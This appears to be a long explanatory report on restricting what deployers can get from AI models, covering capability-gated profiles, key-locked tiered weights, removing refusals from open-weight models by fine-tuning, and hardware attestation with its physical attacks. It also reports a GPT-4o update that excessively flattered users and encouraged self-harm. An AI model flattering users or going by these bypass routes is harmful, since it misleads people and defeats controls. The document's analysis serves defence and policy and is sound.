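To find a profile, the software tries many combinations of settings and looks for one that lowers scores in the restricted subject but not elsewhere. The best result is partly luck, because some settings happen to suit the test questions. Vanagas and colleagues therefore split the questions in half before the search, used one half to search, and measured the chosen profiles once on the other.

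The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous uses of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Restricted subject | Drop on the questions used for the search | Drop on held-out questions | Held-out score, full access | Held-out score, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 points | 3.8 points | 65.1% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 16.0 points | 5.3 points | 47.8% | 42.5% |
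| Cybersecurity | 3.4 points | −1.0 points | 41.6% | 42.6% |

The effect on biology fell by half and the effect on chemistry by two thirds. The cybersecurity profile made the model slightly better at cybersecurity, the subject it was meant to restrict. Even with the chemistry profile, the model kept most of its advantage over guessing. A host could not honestly tell a regulator that these customers had no access to hazardous biology.

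Vanagas and colleagues searched for profiles that made the model no more than 10% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. They found none for cybersecurity and used one at 12%. GRAM also had its weakest result in cybersecurity, but the explanation here may be different. The model could answer fewer of the cybersecurity questions to begin with, and on questions it could answer at full access, cybersecurity was about as easy to suppress as biology.

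Restrictions combined fairly well. On held-out questions, biology scores fell by 3.8 points under the biology profile alone and by 6.1 under all three profiles. Vanagas and colleagues prove that adding a restriction cannot weaken an existing one if lowering a setting never improves the model's score. That assumption did not always hold. Lowering a single setting raised accuracy in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 points. Combining whole profiles, however, weakened no restriction by more than 2.4 points on the held-out questions, and none of these losses was statistically significant.

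### Harmless restrictions can do harm together

However, two restrictions that each preserve the model's usefulness may not preserve it together. Suppose the model answers a history question correctly whenever the right answer scores higher than any wrong answer, and the right answer leads by 3. The biology and chemistry restrictions each reduce that lead by 2. Either one alone leaves a lead of 1, so the model still answers correctly, but both together reduce it to −1, and the model gets the question wrong. If every history question were like this, the model would get a perfect score when tested with either restriction alone and zero with both.

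Vanagas and colleagues use this argument to prove that testing restrictions separately cannot put any limit on the damage from combining them. They also saw the effect in SmolLM2-1.7B, another small model. Each of the three profiles alone changed the model's score in unrelated subjects, such as history and law, by at most 1.6 points, but together they lowered it by 17.1 points.

A host therefore has to test every combination it sells. If customers can choose any mix of ten restrictions, there are 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. A few standard packages would be much easier to test, but they would give customers less precise access.

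### What a denial guarantees

The methods give a host quite different grounds for saying that it has denied a capability:

| Method | What controls access | What a denial establishes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SudoLM | Key in the prompt | The model refused | Someone shares the key, or gets around the refusal |
| He and colleagues' adapters | Account | The model refused | A new attack gets around the refusal |
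| AdapterSwap and FlexOlmo | Account or data permission | The part trained on restricted data did not run | The rest of the model knows the subject from other data |
| Least-privilege networks | Allocator's decision | The model ran with fewer components | The remaining components are enough for the task |
| Private experts | Account | The private experts did not run | The public model already has the skill |
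| Capability-gated deployment | Profile tied to the account | The model ran at the tested settings | The drop is too small, or customers pool answers |

A company that wants to protect its own documents may only need to know that the part of the model trained on them did not run, since the public model's training data probably never included them. A developer worried about weapons needs evidence about what the whole model can still do, and so far that evidence is weak.

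These guarantees hold only if customers can send requests but cannot access the weights. Someone with a copy of a least-privilege network can set g to its maximum, as *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* points out in its review of earlier methods. Someone with Huang and Singh's complete model can change the permission to true, and fine-tuning on a single good example may be enough to break a password lock. The host could leave the private experts or restricted adapters out of the copy it hands over, but then a customer entitled to them has to receive them separately and can pass them on. A hospital that must keep patient data on its own computers therefore gets either a model without the restricted part or one whose settings it can change.

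## Can published weights contain a capability that only key holders can use?

A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers controls the classifiers and logs, and it has no account that the developer could suspend. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), determined attackers could train the refusals out of these open-weight models, and OpenAI would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

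*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

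A developer that wants to publish weights and still restrict a capability has to build the restriction into the weights. It can leave the capability out, make the model's safeguards harder to train away, or include the capability in a form that works only with a secret key.

### Leaving the capability out

If a developer filters a subject out of the training data, the model has no hidden knowledge of it for a deployer to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models still resisted relearning the subject after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training.

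The filtered models could still answer questions about the subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the relevant text.

Other results on filtering training data are less encouraging. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. With refusals trained out of both models, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology. Halving the data is much milder than removing it, so this result may reflect OpenAI's filter more than filtering in general. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance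 in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in short fine-tuning runs and found that the advantage of filtering could disappear or reverse under different test conditions.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains how the company decided to publish its Inkling models, describes filtering training data as an open research question. Much dangerous biology depends on specific laboratory findings that a model has to learn from its training data, which favours filtering. But a model that reasons well might work out some of what the developer removed.

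### Making safeguards harder to train away

Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a safeguard working after someone changes the weights. Developers often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. In independent tests, according to Casper and colleagues, the best methods withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps. The longer-lasting methods tend to make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

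*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tests to 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 with special defences. For every model, at least one kind of modification greatly increased harmful answers while lowering the score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. The tests measured refusals, so the result does not apply directly to models that never learned a subject. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly concludes that current safeguards typically fail under some of the changes a deployer could make.

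Even a large improvement in tamper resistance might not be enough. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer can therefore hope to make tampering more expensive, but not impossible.

### How a key rearranges a model

Both approaches deny the capability to everyone, including fully certified virologists. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, by El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, proposes a tiered language model, a single set of published weights that behaves differently for people who have a key.

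The key is a list of swaps. Each swap exchanges two neurons in different layers, or two attention heads (the parts of a transformer that carry information between words). Suppose the key pairs neuron 12 in layer 3 with neuron 40 in layer 9. Both neurons keep their weights, but each now receives its input from the other's layer and sends its output there. The swaps involve about 5% of the model's parameters. Applying the key reorders the numbers in the model file without changing them, and applying it again restores the original order.

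Without the key, the model runs in its public arrangement and works like any other. The key switches it to the keyed arrangement, which adds the additional capability. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues were vulnerable to prompts that imitated the password. This method avoids that weakness because the key never appears in the prompt.

### Training both arrangements

In the first stage, the developer trains both arrangements together, from scratch, on public text. Call the movable 5% of the weights S and the other 95% R. L_public is the loss of the public arrangement and L_keyed is the loss of the keyed one. The training software adjusts the weights using these gradients:

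for S: gradient of L_keyed

for R: ½ × gradient of L_public + ½ × gradient of L_keyed

The public arrangement uses the weights in S but doesn't affect how they change, so it has to learn to depend mainly on R to predict text well. This prepares it for the second stage, when the developer changes S again.

In the second stage, the developer fine-tunes the keyed arrangement on private data, such as virology papers. It freezes R and changes only S, so as to minimise

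L_private + β × D_public

L_private is the keyed arrangement's loss on the private data. D_public measures how far the public arrangement's predictions have moved from what they were before this stage. It is a KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the model used to give two possible next words a probability of 50% each and now gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is

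0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.4) ≈ 0.02

The number β sets how much this drift counts. El Feghali and colleagues used 0.1, so the drift in the example adds 0.002 to the total. A lower β lets the keyed arrangement learn more from the private data but disturbs its earlier abilities more. (They also added a small penalty to keep the weights in S from growing too large.)

### Spanish, instructions and invented people

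El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters on English web pages, then used three harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones.

| Private data | Parameters | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens of Spanish | 650 million | Steady improvement in Spanish, stable English | No improvement in Spanish, stable English |
| Examples of following instructions | 650 million | Win rate above 85% | Win rate about 15% |
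| Biographies of 400 invented people | 180 million | Recalled every fact tested | Recalled none |

The separation is clear in all three, but the models are weak. Given the Spanish for "The capital of Spain is", the keyed arrangement continued with "one of the cities of the province of Madrid", which is grammatical but does not name the capital. The public arrangement repeated a fragment of the prompt.

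For the second task, another model judged the answers. The two win rates add up to about 100%, and the keyed arrangement started at about 50%, which suggests that the judge compared the two arrangements with each other. If so, the keyed arrangement's 85% win rate was against a model with no training in following instructions, which is easy to beat.

The biographies are the most exact test. Each invented person had an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary, and an answer counted only if it matched completely. A model cannot guess a salary such as $83,472, so a correct answer from the public arrangement would have been clear evidence of a leak.

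### The cost of a second arrangement

Running both arrangements at every step of pretraining roughly doubles the computation. In a separate test on the smaller model, El Feghali and colleagues ran the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps, which adds about 5%, and it learned Spanish almost as well afterwards. The main experiments used the every-step schedule, so nobody has shown that the less frequent one works equally well for the other tasks or for larger models. The public arrangement also needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary model.

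The key is tiny. For the 180-million-parameter model, it takes up at least 5.85 KiB, while a LoRA adapter that learned Spanish about equally well takes up 3 MiB, or 560 times as much. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the estimates are 266 KiB for the key and 1.9 GiB for the adapter. These key sizes are theoretical minimums, and the files in use are larger. The key can be so small because the public download already contains the trained weights, so everyone who downloads the model has the restricted capability on their disk, in a form they are not supposed to be able to use.

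### Several levels of access

A developer can also train a model with several keys, each moving a different set of weights. El Feghali and colleagues gave a 180-million-parameter model three keys and added German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. As they added each language, a further penalty preserved the ones already there. The public arrangement's loss changed by less than 0.005 throughout. For comparison, the 650-million-parameter model's loss was 0.34 lower than the smaller model's.

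The levels are cumulative, so someone at level three applies all three keys and gets all three languages. This suits an organisation with graded security clearances but not a hospital and a security firm, since neither should get everything the other has. The published method does not let an operator choose capabilities freely, because applying only the second key would put the model in an arrangement it never used during training. GRAM's modules come closer to allowing this because an operator can switch each one on or off separately.

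### Attempts to get in without the key

Anyone can study published weights for as long as they like, so El Feghali and colleagues tested three ways around the lock.

The first test simulated an attacker who has part of the private data by fine-tuning the public arrangement on half of the 400 biographies and asking about the other half. Even after 100 passes through the data, the model recalled none of the remaining facts and did no better than a model that had never contained them. Password-locked models were much worse at resisting attack in comparable tests.

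But the biographies make this test easier for the defender, because one invented person's salary gives no clue to another's. With a skill such as Spanish, anyone who fine-tunes the public arrangement of the weights on Spanish will teach the model some Spanish, even if the lock works. The lock should therefore be judged by whether the hidden training makes the model learn faster than an ordinary model would, which the published attacks do not measure.

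They also simulated a partial leak by applying random portions of the key, 100 times for each size. Recall of the biographies stayed near zero until the portion exceeded 90%. This is reassuring about partial leaks, but the result comes only from the smaller model and the biographies. A partial key might recover more of a skill such as Spanish, where a model's output can be partly right.

The private training left traces. Neurons in S tended to have smaller weights than others. A simple detector that was given the number of neurons in S used this difference to pick them out, with a score of about 0.54, where 1 would be perfect. An attacker who knows which neurons move still doesn't know which to exchange with which, and there are far too many possible pairings to try them all. But a cleverer attack could use the traces to narrow the search.

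El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no cryptographic proof of security and that these three tests do not cover every attack. According to *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), researchers recovered information about the key of HPNN, an earlier, related design for locking a model to a device, without reading the key. This shows that an attacker may not need to steal a key, but because HPNN works differently, it doesn't show that tiered models have the same flaw.

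The research group at McGill University has released tiered models with 20 million to 650 million parameters. The download page for McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M* includes the key, so outsiders can now try the model for themselves.

### What has to happen before pretraining

A developer cannot add this kind of lock to a finished model. El Feghali and colleagues swapped 5% of the parameters of Qwen3-8B at random, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. In a smaller experiment, they fine-tuned an ordinary model after rearranging its parameters, and it recovered only part of its lost performance. A company that builds on Llama or Qwen therefore can't use the method unless the original developer planned for it.

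The developer also has to keep the restricted subject out of the public training text. If the web pages used in the first stage contain a lot of virology, the public arrangement will learn virology too, and the key will protect only what the private data adds. The experiments avoided this problem because English web pages teach a model little Spanish and nothing about invented people. For a dangerous subject, the developer would also need a good data filter, which raises the problems of deciding what to remove.

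Cybersecurity, where GRAM had its weakest result, would probably be even harder. No experiment has tested locking virology or hacking skills in a tiered model, and models of this size may be too small to have such skills in any useful form.

### Sharing a key and taking it back

Since the developer trains the model for one particular set of swaps, every approved deployer at the same level gets the same key. If a thousand laboratories have the key and one publishes it, nobody can tell from the key which one did. A deployer can also pass on the capability without sharing the key, by applying the swaps, saving the rearranged model and distributing it as an ordinary file.

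The developer can stop giving out the key, but it cannot make the key stop working on existing copies. A new key would require a new model, because both arrangements have to be trained together from the start, and people who kept the old model could still use it with the old key. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* makes the same distinction for models on customers' devices, where revocation can cut off future updates and keys but cannot recall weights that someone has already extracted.

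*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) describes a way to give each user a separate credential for a published model. The developer distorts some of the model's weights and splits the number needed to correct each distortion into two factors. The developer builds one factor into the published weights and keeps the other out of them. Each user's credential, derived from a master key, decrypts the missing factor. The developer can therefore issue credentials one at a time and has a better chance of tracing one that leaks.

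The decrypted factor must still be the same for everybody who has the same file. If the correction is 6 and the published weights contain the factor 2, every user needs the factor 3. A user who can read that factor from the computer's memory can give it to anyone, and withdrawing the user's credential will not prevent this. The developer would have to hide the factor from the machine's owner, which protected chips are designed to do.

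### When the deployer fine-tunes a locked model

Nobody seems to have measured how a deployer's own fine-tuning affects the lock. The published test used an attacker's fine-tuning to look for leaks, but did not measure whether the key system still worked afterwards.

Suppose a hospital downloads the public model, fine-tunes all its weights on discharge letters and later qualifies for the key. The fine-tuning changed the weights in S while they were in their public positions, and nothing in it protected how they work in their keyed arrangement. When the hospital applies the key, the restricted capability may be intact, damaged or gone. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning might do little harm, but that is a guess.

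An adapter would be safer, because the hospital could detach it and apply the key to recover the developer's keyed model. It is unclear whether the hospital could use the adapter and the key together, since the adapter was trained on the public arrangement.

If a deployer that already has the key fine-tunes the keyed arrangement in the usual way, it also changes the 95% of the weights that the key leaves in place. Some of what it teaches the model, perhaps including confidential material, could then become available without the key. The developer's method guards against this by freezing those weights and penalising drift, and a careful deployer could do the same. But it would then have to fit its own material into the 5% that already holds the restricted capability, and might overwrite some of that capability.

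### Locking a capability or withholding it

A developer could get a similar result by publishing a model without the restricted capability and sending approved deployers a separate adapter. El Feghali and colleagues argue that separate adapters are harder to run efficiently for many customers, and that keeping weights secret prevents outside researchers from studying them. A single published file avoids both problems, which is especially useful to a developer that wants people to examine its work.

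The outcome is much the same whether an approved deployer leaks the adapter or the key. But people without the adapter have nothing to unlock, whereas anyone can keep a copy of a published tiered model until somebody finds a better attack, which would then work on every copy.

Casper and colleagues discuss a compromise called split deployment, in which the customer's machine runs some layers of the model and the developer's server runs the rest, so the developer can cut off a customer. But the two machines have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Split deployment would also be a problem for a hospital that cannot let patient information leave the building.

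The harm from a failed lock depends on the capability. A company that locks a paid translation feature would lose some sales if the key got out, and it may accept that risk so that it can offer a simple download. The present evidence is too thin to justify publishing knowledge that could help someone start a pandemic, even in a locked file.

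## Can hardware enforce a policy on a machine the deployer owns?

A hospital that runs a locked model on an ordinary computer can read the key from the computer's memory and pass it on. To prevent this, the developer needs a part of the machine that even its owner cannot read. Some processors and AI chips have one, called a trusted execution environment. It encrypts a program's memory with keys that the operating system and administrators never have. They can start and stop the program, but they cannot read or change it while it runs.

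The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software it has loaded. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so a remote user can check which program is running before sending it a secret. Chip makers sell the combination as "confidential computing". Cloud customers use it to hide their data from the company that runs the servers. A model developer can use it to hide the model's weights from a customer who owns the server.

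### From an encrypted file to a running model

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains how this works. Suppose a developer sends a hospital a model as an encrypted file. The hospital's server starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, inside the protected environment. Software in the virtual machine requests the decryption key from an outside key server and sends evidence signed by the processor and the GPU (the chip that does most of a model's computing). A verification service compares the evidence with measurements of approved software, and may ask the chip maker to confirm it. If everything matches, the key server sends the key into the protected memory, where the software decrypts the weights. Doctors can then use the model, but an administrator who inspects the server's memory sees only encrypted data.

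These checks establish the state of the machine, but an access policy also needs a check on the deployer. The key server could make that check at the same moment by looking up whether the hospital's licence is still valid. In the terms of Hu and colleagues, the key server would be the policy decision point and the protected software would be the enforcement point. The hospital would control neither, even though it would own the server on which the protected software runs.

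The developer could also use a separate key for each restricted part of a model. A hospital might get the keys to the main weights and a medical module, but not to a module for finding software flaws. Protected hardware would also help secure Huang and Singh's private experts, which anyone with the complete model can switch on by editing a permission. If the owner altered the code that checks the permission, the attestation would no longer match and the key server would withhold the key. Nobody seems to have tested these combinations.

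An attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is free of faults. NVIDIA says its design does not cover flaws in the application itself. A prompt that gets around a model's refusals on the developer's servers will probably work just as well on the hospital's.

The developer also cannot see how people use the model. In NVIDIA's related reference design, the developer sees neither inputs nor outputs, and the customer controls which operational data anyone may log. The approved software could include a classifier that blocks certain requests immediately, but the developer could not detect a suspicious pattern over several weeks. Anthropic wants retained data in its security programme so that it can detect such patterns.

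Fine-tuning becomes harder for a deployer, such as a hospital, that cannot read the weights it wants to adjust. The developer could supply approved training software that runs inside the protected environment and produces an adapter. The developer would then have to decide whether to let the hospital attach an adapter that nobody outside the hospital had tested.

### A lapsed licence and a 30-day key

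A key with an expiry date lets the developer withdraw a capability without visiting the machine. Suppose keys last 30 days and a clinic renews its key on 1 June. If the state suspends the clinic's licence on 2 June, the key server will refuse the next renewal, but the current key will work until 1 July, 29 days after the suspension. Among clinics that renew only when their keys run out, the average delay between suspension and loss of the capability would be about 15 days.

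The developer could make the software check in every day and stop as soon as the server reports a suspension. This works for a clinic that stays connected, but a clinic can unplug the network cable and keep the capability until its latest key expires. If the daily check also renews the key, a clinic that unplugs before the suspension reaches it has at least 29 days left.

Keys that expire sooner reduce this period, but they make honest deployers depend more on their connection. If keys lasted one day, a weekend outage of the key server would switch off the model in every hospital that used it. Thirty days may be acceptable for a paid translation feature or for calculating drug doses. It seems far too long for developing exploits, since a security firm that has lost its approval could attack many systems in a month.

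When the key expires, the software must also erase the decrypted weights, because it can go on using them without the key. It also needs a clock that the owner cannot set back. A connected machine can get the time from a trusted server, while an offline machine needs a protected clock or some other limit, such as a maximum number of answers. That count has to survive a restart, or the owner could reset it by switching the machine off and on.

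When an offline machine reaches the expiry date, the software can stop or carry on. Stopping is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, but the hospital may be offline because of a storm or a cyberattack, which is when its staff most need help. If the restricted capabilities have their own keys, the software can switch off only those capabilities and keep the general model running.

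Some deployers never connect their machines to a network, so they have to receive each new key some other way, such as on a memory stick that a courier brings every month. If the key has no expiry date, somebody has to fetch the machine to end the deployer's access.

### Closed models on customers' premises

Google was the first large developer to offer this kind of deployment for a leading closed model. In April 2025, it announced that Gemini would run on customers' premises on NVIDIA systems, with or without an internet connection (Shirodkar, 2025). TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* noted at the time that Anthropic and OpenAI did not support this for their latest models.

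A version that the customer can own outright followed a year later. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a Dell machine with eight GPUs, sold through the cloud company Cirrascale. It can stay disconnected from the internet and from Google. The weights exist only in memory that empties when the power goes off. According to Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, a machine that detects tampering shuts down, records a marker and must then go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Customers update Gemini by briefly connecting the machine over a private line. Those who can never connect theirs receive a replacement server, and the old one is wiped.

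Anthropic's models became available on customers' premises on 2 December 2026. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the customer provides the space and power, while Amazon's cloud division, AWS, installs and runs the machines. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Fable in a limited number of regions. The Turkish bank Akbank, an early customer, has to follow local rules on where it keeps data. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are coming to the same service.

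AWS has more control than a developer whose customer runs the machine, because AWS staff look after the equipment. It can withdraw a model much as it would in one of its own data centres. The hardware protection is still useful, and Amazon states that its operators cannot see customers' data while a model is running. But this arrangement does not show whether a chip can enforce a policy against its owner.

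Several other companies use the technique. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* mentions Dell and SpaceXAI, which use it to protect weights on business customers' premises, and Deepgram, which does the same for speech models. Cohere uses it mainly to benefit customers. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company wants to assure businesses that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can see their data.

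All these offerings protect a whole model and the data it processes. A developer could use the same technology to withhold individual capabilities, but it would have to add the rules and the separate keys.

### How much slower a protected model runs

Encryption takes time, and customers would be reluctant to use it if it caused a large slowdown. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss in how much text an NVIDIA H100 could produce, and the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap between protected and unprotected performance, though the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protected.

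The most detailed measurements are for NVIDIA's B200. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on the same machine with protection on and off:

| Work on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering requests, one GPU, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Answering requests, four GPUs, well-configured software | About 1.5% |
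| Answering requests, eight GPUs, well-configured software | About 3% |
| Training, eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Answering requests, one GPU, unmodified software | About 35–39% |

Protection slows communication, because the processor encrypts its instructions to the GPU and the GPUs encrypt what they send to one another. The calculations on the GPU take no longer. Each piece of work that the processor submits takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a simulated step of text generation, the processor submitted 181 pieces separately, and the step took 2.41 times as long with protection on. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as a single piece, it took only 1.04 times as long.

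Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits if the measured slowdown is small. But they also published results for unfavourable configurations, which makes their findings more believable. A hospital with a good configuration will hardly notice the slowdown, but one that installs standard software could lose more than a third of its capacity. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed that the security works.

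### When the owner opens the server

In 2025, several academic teams defeated protected environments on Intel and AMD server processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory. One team recovered keys that the processors use to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can forge an attestation that approved software is running in a protected environment. The key server would then send the model's key to a machine where the owner can read everything. Protection on the GPU would help little, because in NVIDIA's design the model's key goes to the virtual machine on the processor.

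Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks. NVIDIA's design treats the operating system, the administrators and the cloud provider as untrusted, so it protects against someone who takes over a server through software. These limits are reasonable for a guarded data centre, where few people can reach the machines, but much less suitable for enforcing an access policy, because a deployer who owns the server can open it in private and take as long as necessary.

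An access policy has to allow for the least trustworthy deployer. VentureBeat's article presents the Gemini machine as safe even in the hands of someone who wants to extract the model. The tamper marker should discourage casual attempts, and a bank would risk its contract and reputation for very little. But one owner who extracts the weights can publish them, and no expiry date will affect those copies. Developers would therefore be wise to limit such machines to customers they would trust without the hardware protections, and to keep the most dangerous capabilities off the machines.

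### Phones, laptops and browsers

Phones and laptops can't run the largest models, but many come with a small model that apps can share. The operating system or browser controls access to this model, mainly according to which app or website requests it.

Mozilla's *Permissions-Policy* documents one such rule, still experimental, for the language model built into a browser. By default, a newspaper's own pages may use the model, but frames showing another company's content may not. The newspaper can let a translation service use the model by marking the service's frame. If the newspaper also publishes a list of permitted addresses, the service's address must be on it. Where use isn't permitted, the browser reports that the model is unavailable, and attempts to use it fail with an error.

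The rule denies outsiders access by default, but it does not depend on the user or the subject. A permitted site can send the model any request, and the rule does not stop a reader from opening another site. It mainly prevents embedded advertisements and other companies' code from using the model without permission.

The companies that supply the models add their own terms. When Apple opened its on-device model to other companies' apps in 2025, it banned certain uses and any attempt to get around the safety guardrails. App makers could train and test adapters for the model, but they needed a permission from Apple, called an entitlement, to ship one in an app. Each adapter worked with only one version of Apple's model, so app makers had to train a new one for every new version. Google required web developers to accept its list of prohibited uses before using the model built into Chrome.

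Apple's entitlement is an unusually direct control over a fine-tuned model, because an iPhone checks an app's permissions before running it. A ban on certain uses is harder to enforce, because Apple can review an app and remove it from the App Store but does not see what people type into a model that runs entirely on their phones. Operating systems will soon pass users' age brackets to apps, and app makers could use them to limit what the built-in model does for children.

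An app maker can still put an open-weight model inside the app. The app then needs neither the built-in model nor permission to use it, although Apple's store rules still apply on an iPhone.

### Licensing the chip instead of the model

Some researchers have proposed controls on the AI chip itself. In one design, the chip stops after a set amount of work until it receives a new licence, a code signed by a regulator or the manufacturer. Smugglers and owners who broke the rules would not get one. Another proposal would let a chip run only approved models. Unlike a key to one developer's weights, a chip licence could also restrict open-weight models.

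In December 2026, governments were considering much more modest measures. The Chip Security Act, a US anti-smuggling bill, would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking advanced AI chips sold abroad, either by location or through inventory checks (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Business Times reported on 9 December that the act was part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

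Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to check locations under the draft: inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could track the chips, though they never put this in writing.

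A location check can work by timing a chip's reply to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond cannot have come from more than 100 kilometres away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

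NVIDIA already has a tool that checks the location and identity of its chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will make it compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips. The company has not given a start date.

An access policy could use a chip's tracked location as one attribute. For example, a key server might refuse machines outside certain countries. Tracking does not reveal which model the chip runs or switch the chip off. Chips that stop working without a valid licence still appear to be only a proposal.

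### Private use and loss of control

Supporters of protected hardware see it as a way to offer strong closed models to deployers who cannot send their data off-site. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are turning to open models because they want guaranteed control over their data. A developer that offers its models only in the cloud may therefore lose those customers to models with no restrictions. With protected hardware, a hospital can keep patient records in the building while the developer keeps its weights secret. NVIDIA adds that customers can rely less on per-request pricing and predict their costs better.

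The critics' arguments are older than language models. In 2003, when computer makers planned to build attestation into ordinary PCs, the security researcher Ross Anderson warned that it would let companies lock in their customers and censor documents remotely. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation proposed an "owner override", which would let a computer's owner send any attestation they chose. This would give control back to the owner, but it would also make any access policy unenforceable, because a deployer could report running approved software while copying the weights.

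How much control a deployer loses depends on what it would have used instead. A customer of a hosted model already accepts that the developer can change the rules or close the account. Moving the same model onto the customer's own server takes away little control and adds privacy. A hospital that would otherwise have run an open-weight model loses much more. Its server stops doing useful work if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or obeys a foreign government's order to withhold the keys. Contracts could reduce this risk, for instance by requiring a long notice period or a spare key held by a third party.

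The objection about censorship is harder to answer with a contract. A filter that blocks methods for growing pathogens could block political subjects just as easily, and an owner who cannot change the software cannot remove it. Publishing the software would at least let outsiders see what it blocks. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish the code that runs its models so that auditors can confirm it does not leak data. But outsiders cannot tell from that code what a developer has trained the weights to avoid.

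### The open-weight alternative

Protected hardware stops the owner from reading one developer's weights but not from running another model, because the same GPU works normally with the protection turned off. A security firm that loses its key can download an open-weight model, train away its refusals and continue working on the same server without attestation or an expiry date.

The firm may have to accept a weaker model, and the policy's effect depends on how much weaker it is. If the closed model can find flaws that no open model can, withholding the key denies the firm that capability. Once an open model catches up, the key still protects the developer's business but no longer keeps the capability from anybody. Chip licences could restrict the open model too, but only if nearly every maker of capable chips took part, and they would not affect chips people already own.

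## Who should decide: the developer, the state or the deployer?

A key server enforces whatever rule someone writes for it. For most restricted capabilities, the developer has written the rule and chosen the customers. In June 2026, the US government took over much of both tasks for a few weeks, first for Anthropic's newest models and then for OpenAI's.

### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department directed it to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the national security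 concern.

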